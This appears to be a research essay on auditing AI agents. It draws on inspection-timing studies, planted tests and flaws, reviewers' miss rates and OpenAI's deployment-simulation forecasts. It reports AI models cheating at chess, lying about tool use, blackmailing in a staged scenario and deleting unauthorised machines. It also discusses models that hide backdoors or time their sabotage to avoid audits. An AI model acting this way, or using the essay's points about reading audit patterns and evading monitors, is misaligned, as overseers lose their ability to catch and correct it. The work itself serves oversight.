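### What nursing homes do between inspections

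The economic models assume that people slack off when an inspection is far off. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) tested this assumption on US nursing homes.

Inspectors visit each home without warning, at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. This schedule makes the visits easy to anticipate. About 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, and the risk of a new inspection is close to zero for the first 35 weeks.

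Most studies of inspections have no data on what happens between visits. But nursing homes have to file daily payroll records, and Gandhi and colleagues combined these with data on patient care into an index of effort for 2017 to 2019. They then compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle.

Effort jumps during the inspection, then falls gradually, staying somewhat raised for about 20 weeks. During that time, inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed the problems they found. Effort then stays low through the middle of the cycle, when a visit is unlikely, and climbs again as the next inspection becomes more likely.

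Patients' survival follows the same curve. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4% lower mortality. A changing mix of patients is unlikely to explain this, because the survival rate that Gandhi and colleagues predicted from patients' health before admission barely changed over the cycle. Homes also increased their effort sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, as one would expect if they were responding to the risk of an inspection.

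The first increases in inspection risk raise effort more than later ones do. A modest risk every week therefore produces more effort on average than no risk for months followed by a high one. Gandhi and colleagues put this into a model and simulated other schedules:

| Change to the inspection schedule | Lives saved by the threat of inspection | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
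| Unpredictable timing, same number of inspections | 10% more | 2.7% less |
| Perfectly predictable timing, same number | 12.9% fewer | less than 1% more |
| 25% more inspections, same predictability | 25% more | somewhat more |

The current system saves an estimated 886 lives a year compared with having no inspections. These estimates come from simulations, and no regulator has tried the alternatives. The November 2025 version of *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* estimated that unpredictable timing raises effort as much as 12% more inspections would, and the May 2026 version lowered that figure to 10%.

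If an AI responds to risk in a similar way, I think this offers two lessons for auditing it. Unannounced checks can still be predictable, for example if auditors always look at the first release of the month. Follow-up visits also seem to matter, since effort stays up while they are possible. Upfront auditing is predictable and has no follow-up visits, since the risk of an audit is 100% for two days and zero for the next 98.

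### What taxpayers do after an audit

Experiments on taxes allow a cleaner comparison of early and late audits, though with much lower stakes. In *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2008) had 120 business students in Trento file taxes on a computer for 60 rounds. Each round, a student received 1,000 units of experimental money and owed 20% of it in tax. The instructions gave the chance of an audit as 15%. Anyone caught underpaying paid the missing tax plus a fine of three times that amount.

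Every student faced nine audits over 60 rounds, but the timing differed among four groups. One group had them at random points. Another had all nine in the first 20 rounds, starting with three in a row. A third had them between rounds 20 and 39, and the last had one every second round up to round 18.

Average tax payments over the 60 rounds did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

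Students who had early audits paid more afterwards than students whose audits came later. Earlier experimenters had called this the echo effect. But compliance fell in every group during long stretches without audits. Kastlunger and colleagues suspected that a single further audit might restore it, and their second experiment supported this.

Kastlunger and colleagues also found that compliance dropped immediately after an audit. This is called the bomb crater effect, after the First World War soldiers who are said to have hidden in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. The students may have been trying to win back the money they had lost in fines, but the researchers think it more likely that the students underestimated the chance of another audit so soon.

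Researchers disagree about whether the drop is real. A student who pays an unusually large amount in one round will probably pay less in the next, whether or not they were audited, so a fall after an audit is weak evidence without a comparison to unaudited students. Kasper and Alm made such a comparison and found no drop. The evidence from real taxpayers is also mixed. Kastlunger and colleagues cite Bergman and Nevarez's analysis of value-added tax in Argentina and Chile, in which audits made evaders less compliant but may have made honest taxpayers more compliant. They also cite Long and Schwartz's comparison of American tax returns, in which audits in 1969 only slightly affected how often people failed to comply in 1971 and did not affect the average amount they evaded.

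Evading the full 200 units saved a student 200 and carried a 15% chance of losing 800, for an average gain of 80 units per round. A student who cared only about money and believed the stated odds would have evaded every time, whatever had happened in earlier rounds. Where the pattern of audits changed behaviour, it must have done so by affecting the students' impressions of the risk or their feelings about it, and there is no strong reason to expect an AI to share these.

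### Does an AI respond to the risk of an audit?

The comparison of 13 flawed outputs with 42 holds whatever goes on inside the AI, as long as its rate of misbehaviour is steady. The results on deterrence hold only if the AI has some idea of how likely an audit is, changes its behaviour in response, and has some reason to avoid getting caught.

A nursing home manager meets all of these conditions. She remembers the last inspection, knows the rules on timing and could lose public funding. A coding AI, however, may start each task with no memory of the previous one. If it can't tell day 2 from day 80, it can't choose to behave well on one and badly on the other, so spreading the audits out would add no deterrence. Early tasks may still differ from later ones, which could make upfront audits unrepresentative, but not because the AI is timing its behavior.

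An AI can pick up clues about audits without remembering them, though. Review comments in the project files would show that people read the code closely in the first week and had stopped by the second month. Instructions sometimes mention who will check the work. An organisation that wants the risk to look constant should probably keep its audit records out of the AI's reach, which takes very little effort.

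It is also unclear what would count as a penalty. Withdrawal or retraining might matter to an AI with aims it wants to pursue later, and the games fit that case quite well, because getting caught ends its chance to pursue them. An AI that misbehaves out of habit, or because it is trying too hard to finish the user's task, may not weigh the risk at all. But even a 2% audit rate might stop the kind of model that Souly and colleagues described, which sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not getting caught.

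An organisation that doesn't know whether its AI misbehaves at a steady rate or waits until the early audits are over can split its audits. Suppose it audits the first 100 tasks and another 100 chosen at random from the rest. If the AI misbehaves on a steady 1% of tasks, this lets through about 23 flawed outputs, compared with 13 if all the audits come first and 42 if all are random. If the AI behaves well during the early audits and then misbehaves on every task, splitting lets through about 97, twice as many as a fully random schedule but a hundredth as many as upfront auditing. I think that is a good compromise unless there is strong evidence that the AI can't tell when people are watching.

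Finding that evidence in real work would be hard. The organisation could tell the AI that people will review half of its tasks and say nothing about the other half, then compare the two. But at a misbehaviour rate of 1%, auditing 100 tasks from each half would find about one backdoor in each, far too few to show a difference. The comparison needs many more opportunities to misbehave than ordinary work provides, so testers would have to create them.

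## What can planted tests and planted flaws measure?

In the running example, planted tests estimate how often the AI misbehaves when given the chance (*a*), and planted flaws estimate how often auditors find a fault when there is one (*s*).

### Why planted tests catch more

Suppose 1% of real tasks give the AI an opportunity to misbehave, and it takes 20% of those opportunities. It then misbehaves on 0.2% of tasks. Even perfect auditors who check the first 200 tasks have only about a 33% chance of catching it (1 − 0.998^200). The same 200 audits are enough for 50 planted tests at four audits each. If the AI recognises none of the tests, the chance that it misbehaves in at least one is over 99.99% (1 − 0.8^50).

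Every planted test gives the AI a chance to misbehave. About 198 of the 200 audits cover tasks that gave it no such chance, so they can't show what it does when it has one.

Clean planted tests also give a tighter bound on the misbehaviour rate than clean random audits do. By the rule of three, 50 clean tests put take-up below about 6%. If 1% of real tasks offer a similar chance to misbehave, the bound is about 6 flawed outputs in 10,000, compared with 150 in 10,000 after 200 clean random audits. But the figure of 6 assumes that the organisation knows what share of tasks offer a chance (*o*). If the share is actually 10%, the bound rises to 60 in 10,000. Someone therefore has to go through ordinary tasks and count the opportunities, which is easier than looking for backdoors because nobody is hiding the opportunities.

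The bound also assumes that the staged chances resemble the real ones and that the AI doesn't recognise the tests. It covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of. If they spread 50 tests evenly over ten kinds, each kind gets five, and an AI that takes 20% of its chances at just one kind has a probability of about 33% of going undetected.

### Building the scene

A planted test needs a believable task, with files to read and tools that respond. Testers can save work by having another model simulate the environment, as Souly and colleagues did. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of staged tests for AI agents, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate each tool's output from the tool's description and the agent's input, because real services may change or become unavailable. The same simulator works for every model and every version of a scene, so testers can change one factor at a time, such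 as whether the agent knows that someone is monitoring it, without rebuilding the rest.

However, an invented file system can contradict itself in ways that a real one would not. These contradictions may help the AI recognise the test. They may also confuse the AI, which makes its later behaviour harder to interpret.

### What a staged act shows

If the AI leaves a security hole in the login code during a planted test, it may have done so on purpose, by mistake, or because it thought the scenario called for it to play a villain.

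In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that people did not intend) often fails to separate these explanations. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts lost credibility after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

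Some of Summerfield and colleagues' examples concern plain error. In one experiment, researchers had models play chess against a strong program and counted how often the models cheated. The researchers included unexpected moves in their definition of cheating because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just be playing badly. The rest of the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim of cheating.

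A model that gives wrong answers after someone tells it to has shown that it follows instructions. A model ordered both to score as highly as possible "at all costs" and to shut itself down has to disobey one of the orders. The result sounds sinister if it keeps working, but a model told to recommend one dessert after hearing that another was better would face much the same conflict. In a well-known experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee, the scenario left the model no other way to reach its goal. The experiment shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in an office where it had alternatives.

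The usual remedy is a control condition. Testers can run each scene in two versions, one in which a hole in the login code would serve some goal of the AI's and one in which it would not. If the AI leaves holes in 5 of 25 tempting versions and 4 of 25 neutral ones, carelessness can explain the result. Holes in 5 tempting versions and no neutral ones would be suspicious, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. The neutral versions use half of the 50 tests, but an AI that misbehaves in 20% of tempting scenes would still have a 99.6% probability of doing so at least once in the other 25.

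Testers should also measure willingness and ability separately. *SchemeArena* studies what agents do unprompted and, separately, how well they perform with guidance. If an AI writes a backdoor only when the prompt includes instructions for writing one, the result is evidence of ability but doesn't show that the AI would do it unprompted.

Even if the AI is role-playing and hides a backdoor because the project reads like a thriller, the backdoor works as well as any other, and some real projects may read like thrillers too. The motive matters mainly for predicting how often the AI would do this in real work. If it hid the backdoor only under extreme pressure, the organisation should ask how often real work applies such pressure before using the result to estimate a rate. One backdoor in a staged test is a good reason to run more versions of the test, removing the pressure step by step.

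### Using known faults to count unknown ones

Software engineers have planted flaws for decades. Harlan Mills of IBM described the method, usually called error seeding, in the early 1970s. Engineers put known faults into a program, let testers search it, and use the share of planted faults found to estimate how many real ones remain.

Suppose that reviewers find 15 of 20 planted flaws and 6 real ones. They have found 75% of the planted flaws, so if both kinds are equally hard to find, the 6 are about 75% of the real ones. The estimated total is

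6 / 0.75 = 8

which leaves 2 real flaws unfound. A teaching problem in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* has larger numbers. Testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones, which implies 300 real faults, 81 of them still in the program.

With only 20 planted flaws, the estimate is rough. Finding 15 of them is compatible with a true detection rate between 51% and 91%, which would put the number of real flaws between about 7 and 12.

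The method also can't estimate the number of real flaws when reviewers find none, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. Reviewers would normally find none when sabotage is rare. The planted flaws still supply the value of *s* in the bound 3/(*Ks*). With 200 clean random audits, the bound on the misbehaviour rate is 2% if *s* is 75%, and 2.9% if it is 51%.

### Are planted flaws as hard to find as real ones?

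The estimate of 8 depends on planted and real flaws being equally hard to find. One way to test that assumption is to measure how much difficulty varies among planted flaws alone. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

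Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The same research team had designed all the defects, but the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. If an organisation's planted flaws resembled the easiest defect and its real flaws resembled the hardest, then after finding 6 real flaws it would estimate a total of 8, when the actual total would be about 75.

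The participants were mostly intermediate programmers, so professional auditors would probably do better. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%. But professional auditors may also face an AI that is trying to hide its backdoors, and this experiment did not involve deliberate concealment.

Detection also depends on what reviewers think they are looking for. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code that contained planted security vulnerabilities. Among those without security instructions, 3% found the harder vulnerability and 21% the easier one. In the groups with security instructions, 46% to 61% found each. An organisation that measures *s* on auditors just briefed on backdoors can't apply the figure to routine code review.

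A flaw's location can also affect whether reviewers find it. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews of Google's Chromium OS that caught real security defects with reviews that missed them. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when they spent longer on the review, and less likely when the change touched more directories. These are correlations, but they suggest that a flaw planted in a short, self-contained file will be easier to find than a backdoor in a change spread across many directories. It is safer to plant flaws in work of every size and calculate *s* separately for each size.

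Auditors' ratings of their own work are an unreliable measure of their accuracy. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they handed in code with the hidden defect still in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident. Without known errors to count, the display would have seemed like a clear success, but people's accuracy did not meaningfully change.

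### People miss rare targets more often

Planted flaws can give a misleading value of *s* if there are too many of them, even if each one is perfectly realistic. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the standard demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Twelve observers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered, overlapping pictures, a little like X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. In the 1% condition, each observer looked at 2,000 pictures.

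Some of this may be motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can start to press the button before they have finished looking. But experts also miss rare targets in real work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this by planting known cases in the daily work of a hospital's breast-screening service.

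Researchers added 100 sets of mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a clinic's regular workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

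The comparison isn't perfect, because the second reading took place in a laboratory and affected no patients. But people would presumably try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake, yet they missed more in that setting.

If 1% of outputs are flawed, a random sample of 200 will include about 2 flawed ones. Adding 20 outputs with planted flaws raises the flawed share to 10%, which may make auditors more alert than usual. An audit team could avoid this by keeping planted flaws to 1% of the outputs it audits, but it would then need about 2,000 audits to plant 20.

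Airports get around the problem by planting fake threats continually. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes threat image projection, a system that many countries require for baggage screening. It adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and screeners find out immediately when they have spotted one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take further training. Because the planting never stops, the score measures how screeners perform under their normal working conditions.

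Constant planting may also make people better at finding real targets. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of ordinary displays. Each student also did a session with 50 extra feedback trials, which contained a T half the time for one group and every time for the other. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts in that session, and false alarms did not rise. But when there were two possible targets, students mainly got better at finding the one that the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. Auditors who regularly see one style of planted backdoor might therefore get better at finding only that style.

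Detection rates also varied by target in a baggage-screening phone game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Seeing common flaws may therefore do little to keep auditors alert to a kind of backdoor they have never seen.

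Planting doesn't always work better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated screening, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. An audit team could also have two people read each program, but on a fixed budget it would then check half as many programs.

### Does the prevalence effect apply to code?

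Code review resembles screening in one important way, which is that the material stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older experiments on attention. The effect also occurs outside images. In a simulated clerical job, email cyberattacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common.

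Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, followed 60 people's attention as they searched for common and rare targets, and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. That explanation would apply to almost any dull task, so an auditor checking the 150th clean program of the week may well have the same problem.

But auditors may spend an hour on a program, running it and tracing what happens to a password, while a picture search takes seconds. The code experiments described above don't settle how much the extra time and testing help. Two-thirds of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set contained some defect, so they don't directly show how well people catch rare ones, but one comparison offers a hint. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of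 11 when a correct task came in between. This is what one would expect if a failure sharpens attention for a short time, though only 18 people contributed to the comparison and the tasks varied in difficulty.

Auditors probably miss a larger share of backdoors when backdoors are rare, but the 30% from the picture searches isn't a reliable estimate for audits. If they do, better AI makes the auditors' job harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as AI becomes more accurate, its remaining errors become rarer and human checkers miss a larger share of them. The paper doesn't measure this, but its argument is a good reason to measure *s* again after each new model, even if the auditors haven't changed.

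### Aiming audits with a suspicion score

Auditors can see flaws more often if they check the work that a trusted monitor scores as most suspicious. Suppose that the AI hides backdoors in 100 of its 10,000 programs, and that 40 of these are among the 200 programs with the highest suspicion scores. The monitor's capture rate is then 40%. Auditors who check those 200 programs see 40 backdoors, compared with an expected 2 in a random sample of the same size. With an *s* of 0.8, they find 32 instead of 1.6. They might do slightly better than that, because one in five of the programs they check is flawed instead of one in a hundred.

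The capture rate and *s* multiply, so a good ranking can't make up for careless auditors. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (2018) shows this with a tool that ranks source files for people to inspect for vulnerabilities. The process found 96% of the vulnerabilities with perfect inspectors, but only 48% with inspectors who missed half of the vulnerabilities in the files they read. A ranking can also direct a second check. A method for choosing which inspected files to recheck selected half of them, which contained 96% of the inspectors' mistakes.

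An organisation can't work out the capture rate from its audits alone. If auditors find 32 backdoors in the top 200 programs, the other 9,800 could contain 60 more or 600. The organisation needs a test set in which it knows where all the flaws are. To make one, it can plant backdoors in copies of ordinary programs. It can then have the monitor score these copies and count how many score above the cut-off for the top 200 real programs.

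This takes less work than measuring *s*, because no auditor has to read anything. Most of the work is in making the flaws. Making many is worth the effort, because 8 captures out of 20 are compatible with a true capture rate anywhere from 19% to 64%, while 80 out of 200 narrow the range to about 33% to 47%.

But a large test set precisely measures only how well a checker catches the kinds of flaw in the set. The checker can do very well on those and still miss other kinds, as *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows in a simulation of checks on American food benefits. When people reviewed just the cases that the AI flagged, only 21 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors, even if the AI caught every error it could detect. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to 27, because the AI couldn't detect some types of error.

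Backdoors may be worse than payment errors in this respect, because a capable AI has a reason to write the kind that monitors miss. A monitor that catches 40% of planted backdoors might catch almost none of those the AI writes itself.

Random audits of low-scoring work are likely to reveal such a gap only if it is large. If 60 of the 9,800 low-scoring programs contain backdoors, 20 random audits have about an 11% chance of including a backdoored program. If the monitor were missing a fault that affected a tenth of the programs, the chance of including an affected one would be 88%.

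The most realistic planted flaws would come from the AI itself. If it hides a backdoor during a planted test, the organisation can give the same code to its auditors and its monitor to see whether they catch the backdoor.

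## Does sampled real traffic predict misbehaviour better than purpose-built tests?

A developer can try a new model on real requests before releasing it. This avoids one weakness of upfront auditing, that a deployment's first tasks may not resemble its later ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI and compared it with tests built from difficult prompts.

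### Replaying old conversations

The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. The new model sees an ordinary mix of requests, with few clues that it is being tested. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades the replies for each kind on the list, and the share that fail is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real traffic to measure how far off the forecast was.

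The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four deployed models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of content OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or sexual content. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. None of the 20 is deliberate sabotage. The forecasts also leave out OpenAI's coding tool, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, which means few of the conversations resemble the coding tasks in the running example.

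### Compared with difficult prompts

Before releasing a model, OpenAI usually tests it for disallowed content with real users' prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these "challenging prompts" don't represent average traffic. These rates could still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one.

Williams and colleagues could make this comparison for nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

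The gap in the 13 cases depends a lot on one category, extremist content, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. Every model's failure rate on that test was 0.0%, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, sampled traffic scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10. The misses still point to a weakness in the challenging prompts, because a test that every model passes can't be used to identify which model is worse.

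The same weakness affects estimates of exact rates. The researchers converted scores on the challenging prompts into rates in real use by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 never failed the prompts about non-violent crime, so this method predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

The simulation gave better rate estimates for GPT-5.4 in 6 of the 9 categories. Its average advantage has a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory because they found a mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Correcting it improved those estimates. The forecasts they registered before GPT-5.4's release had a p-value of 0.13. The improved forecasts they registered in April, after the release but before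 anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, had a p-value of 0.006 before the correction.

This is decent evidence that real traffic predicts ordinary content violations better than a collection of old failures does. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's greater emphasis on production traffic, arguing that for most of these categories typical performance matters more than performance on adversarial prompts.

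### Compared with the old model's rate

It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation did not beat this forecast across all 20 categories, although Williams and colleagues had predicted that it would.

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives a rate *f*, and *x* of *n* real replies turn out to be misbehaviour, the score is

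−[*x* ln *f* + (*n* − *x*) ln(1 − *f*)] / *n*

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the data give no support to the prediction. The table shows six of the categories, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Closer guess |
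|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

The average depends heavily on the common categories, because the score counts every reply. The simulation's error on fabricated facts, a factor of 2.5, hurt its average more than its error on calculator hacking, a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise than others, so I wouldn't read much into a narrow loss that depends on it. A narrow win would have been equally weak evidence, since it would have depended on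 the category for lying about tools.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across three deployments. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

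The simulation does look better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. Still, a developer can't learn about a change from the old rate alone, and would want to know before release about a change like the threefold rise in lying about tools.

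### The calculator problem

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. According to an earlier OpenAI post quoted by the online commenter Jayjader, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools.

Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have discovered this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, even though the conversations it used came from GPT-5, which didn't have the problem. This is a clear advantage over purpose-built tests, because nobody would have thought to build one for this behaviour. But the behaviour was common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit, so this is only one fairly easy success.

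The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast implied a drop from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, and the rate instead more than tripled.

To find the sources of forecast error, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. If the misbehaviour rate in this simulation differs from the rate in real GPT-5.4 traffic, the simulated environment must differ from the real one. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently on its own conversations than on GPT-5.2's, the mix of requests has changed. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect copy of it, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

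Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve users. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because web search results or files may have changed since the original conversation.

### Rates that move within a deployment

Rates also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. The largest changes, though, tended to come with a new model.

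Some of the weekly variation probably reflects OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions, and some is probably noise. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 200,000 conversations over four weeks. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear only about five times a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance.

If even part of the variation is real, it is another reason not to treat the first two days as typical. Someone who audits 200 tasks in a week with unusually little misbehaviour will underestimate the rate, even if the AI isn't timing its misbehaviour. The study's check of GPT-5.4 has a milder version of this problem, since it covers only one to three weeks after release. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations, which are probably closest to what the new model will face.

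### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose that a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations. The chance that a simulation of one million conversations includes it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

For misbehaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a 95% chance of seeing one case would take a sample of about 30 million conversations. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit reliably notices a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times in the sample, and a 95% chance of that would take about 157 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and says that the method complements red-teaming and targeted tests for rare risks.

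One proposed remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct the estimated rate for the oversampling. If all the failures occurred in an identifiable 1% of conversations, a million samples from that 1% would include ten failures on average. This provides much of the benefit of planted tests while using real requests, because it gives the model many more opportunities to misbehave. It fails if the dangerous opportunity is new, for example because the old model never had access to the login code.

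These sample sizes are possible only because models do the grading. If people read 200 of GPT-5.4's real replies instead, the sample would have about a 48% chance of including even one case of fabricated facts, that model's most common problem, and about a 7% chance of including calculator hacking. Replaying real tasks makes the sample more representative, but it doesn't let people review more replies on the same budget.

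Automated grading also limits what the accuracy figures show. If the grader misses half of all lies in both the simulation and real traffic, the forecast still looks accurate. Several categories depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. A lie would not be counted if the reasoning didn't reveal it. An organisation could use some of its human audits to check the grader, including on replies with planted flaws.

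### Follow-up tests

Outside researchers can't repeat the main comparison, because it uses OpenAI's private conversation logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll both worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

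In the main study's version of this test, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use and multi-step tasks. WildChat mostly lacks such work, so old chats would be a poor guide to a coding agent.

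Sheahan and Carroll also compared real requests with purpose-built tests. Fifteen models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial scenarios meant to elicit serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on which model behaved better in 53 of 55 pairs.

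One explanation is that ordinary requests reveal a general tendency that also shows up when the stakes are high. Another is that common faults, such as overconfidence, determine most of a model's Petri score. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. If it is the second, neither ranking is much help in predicting rare sabotage. Either way, the purpose-built scenarios ranked these models almost exactly as real requests did, so real traffic has no obvious advantage for an organisation that only wants a ranking.

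OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts. Its card for GPT-5.6 reports a median simulation error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, measured by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. This is disappointing, because the method's main attraction is that anyone with the logs can later check a forecast.

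### Planted tests and replayed coding work

The study's challenging prompts differ from the planted tests discussed here. In most of the nine categories, the user wants the forbidden content and the model fails by providing it, whereas a planted test for sabotage checks whether the model inserts a backdoor nobody asked for. The study therefore doesn't show that upfront auditing beats honeypotting, or that replayed traffic would reveal a model that sabotages code.

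OpenAI's replays of its own employees' coding work come closer. Another model imitates the tools, so the model under test can't damage real systems. The replays predicted more serious overreach for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of Sol's real internal use found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

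OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. It has not observed any such actions from GPT-5.6 Sol, and only artificial cases have ever triggered this level. Artificial cases are therefore the only way to check whether the monitor would detect such a plan.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported both a planted test and a replay for the same model. For the planted test, researchers gave models very hard hacking exercises and put a second, easier target in the surrounding test software. A well-behaved model should leave this target alone, even if it keeps failing the exercise. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

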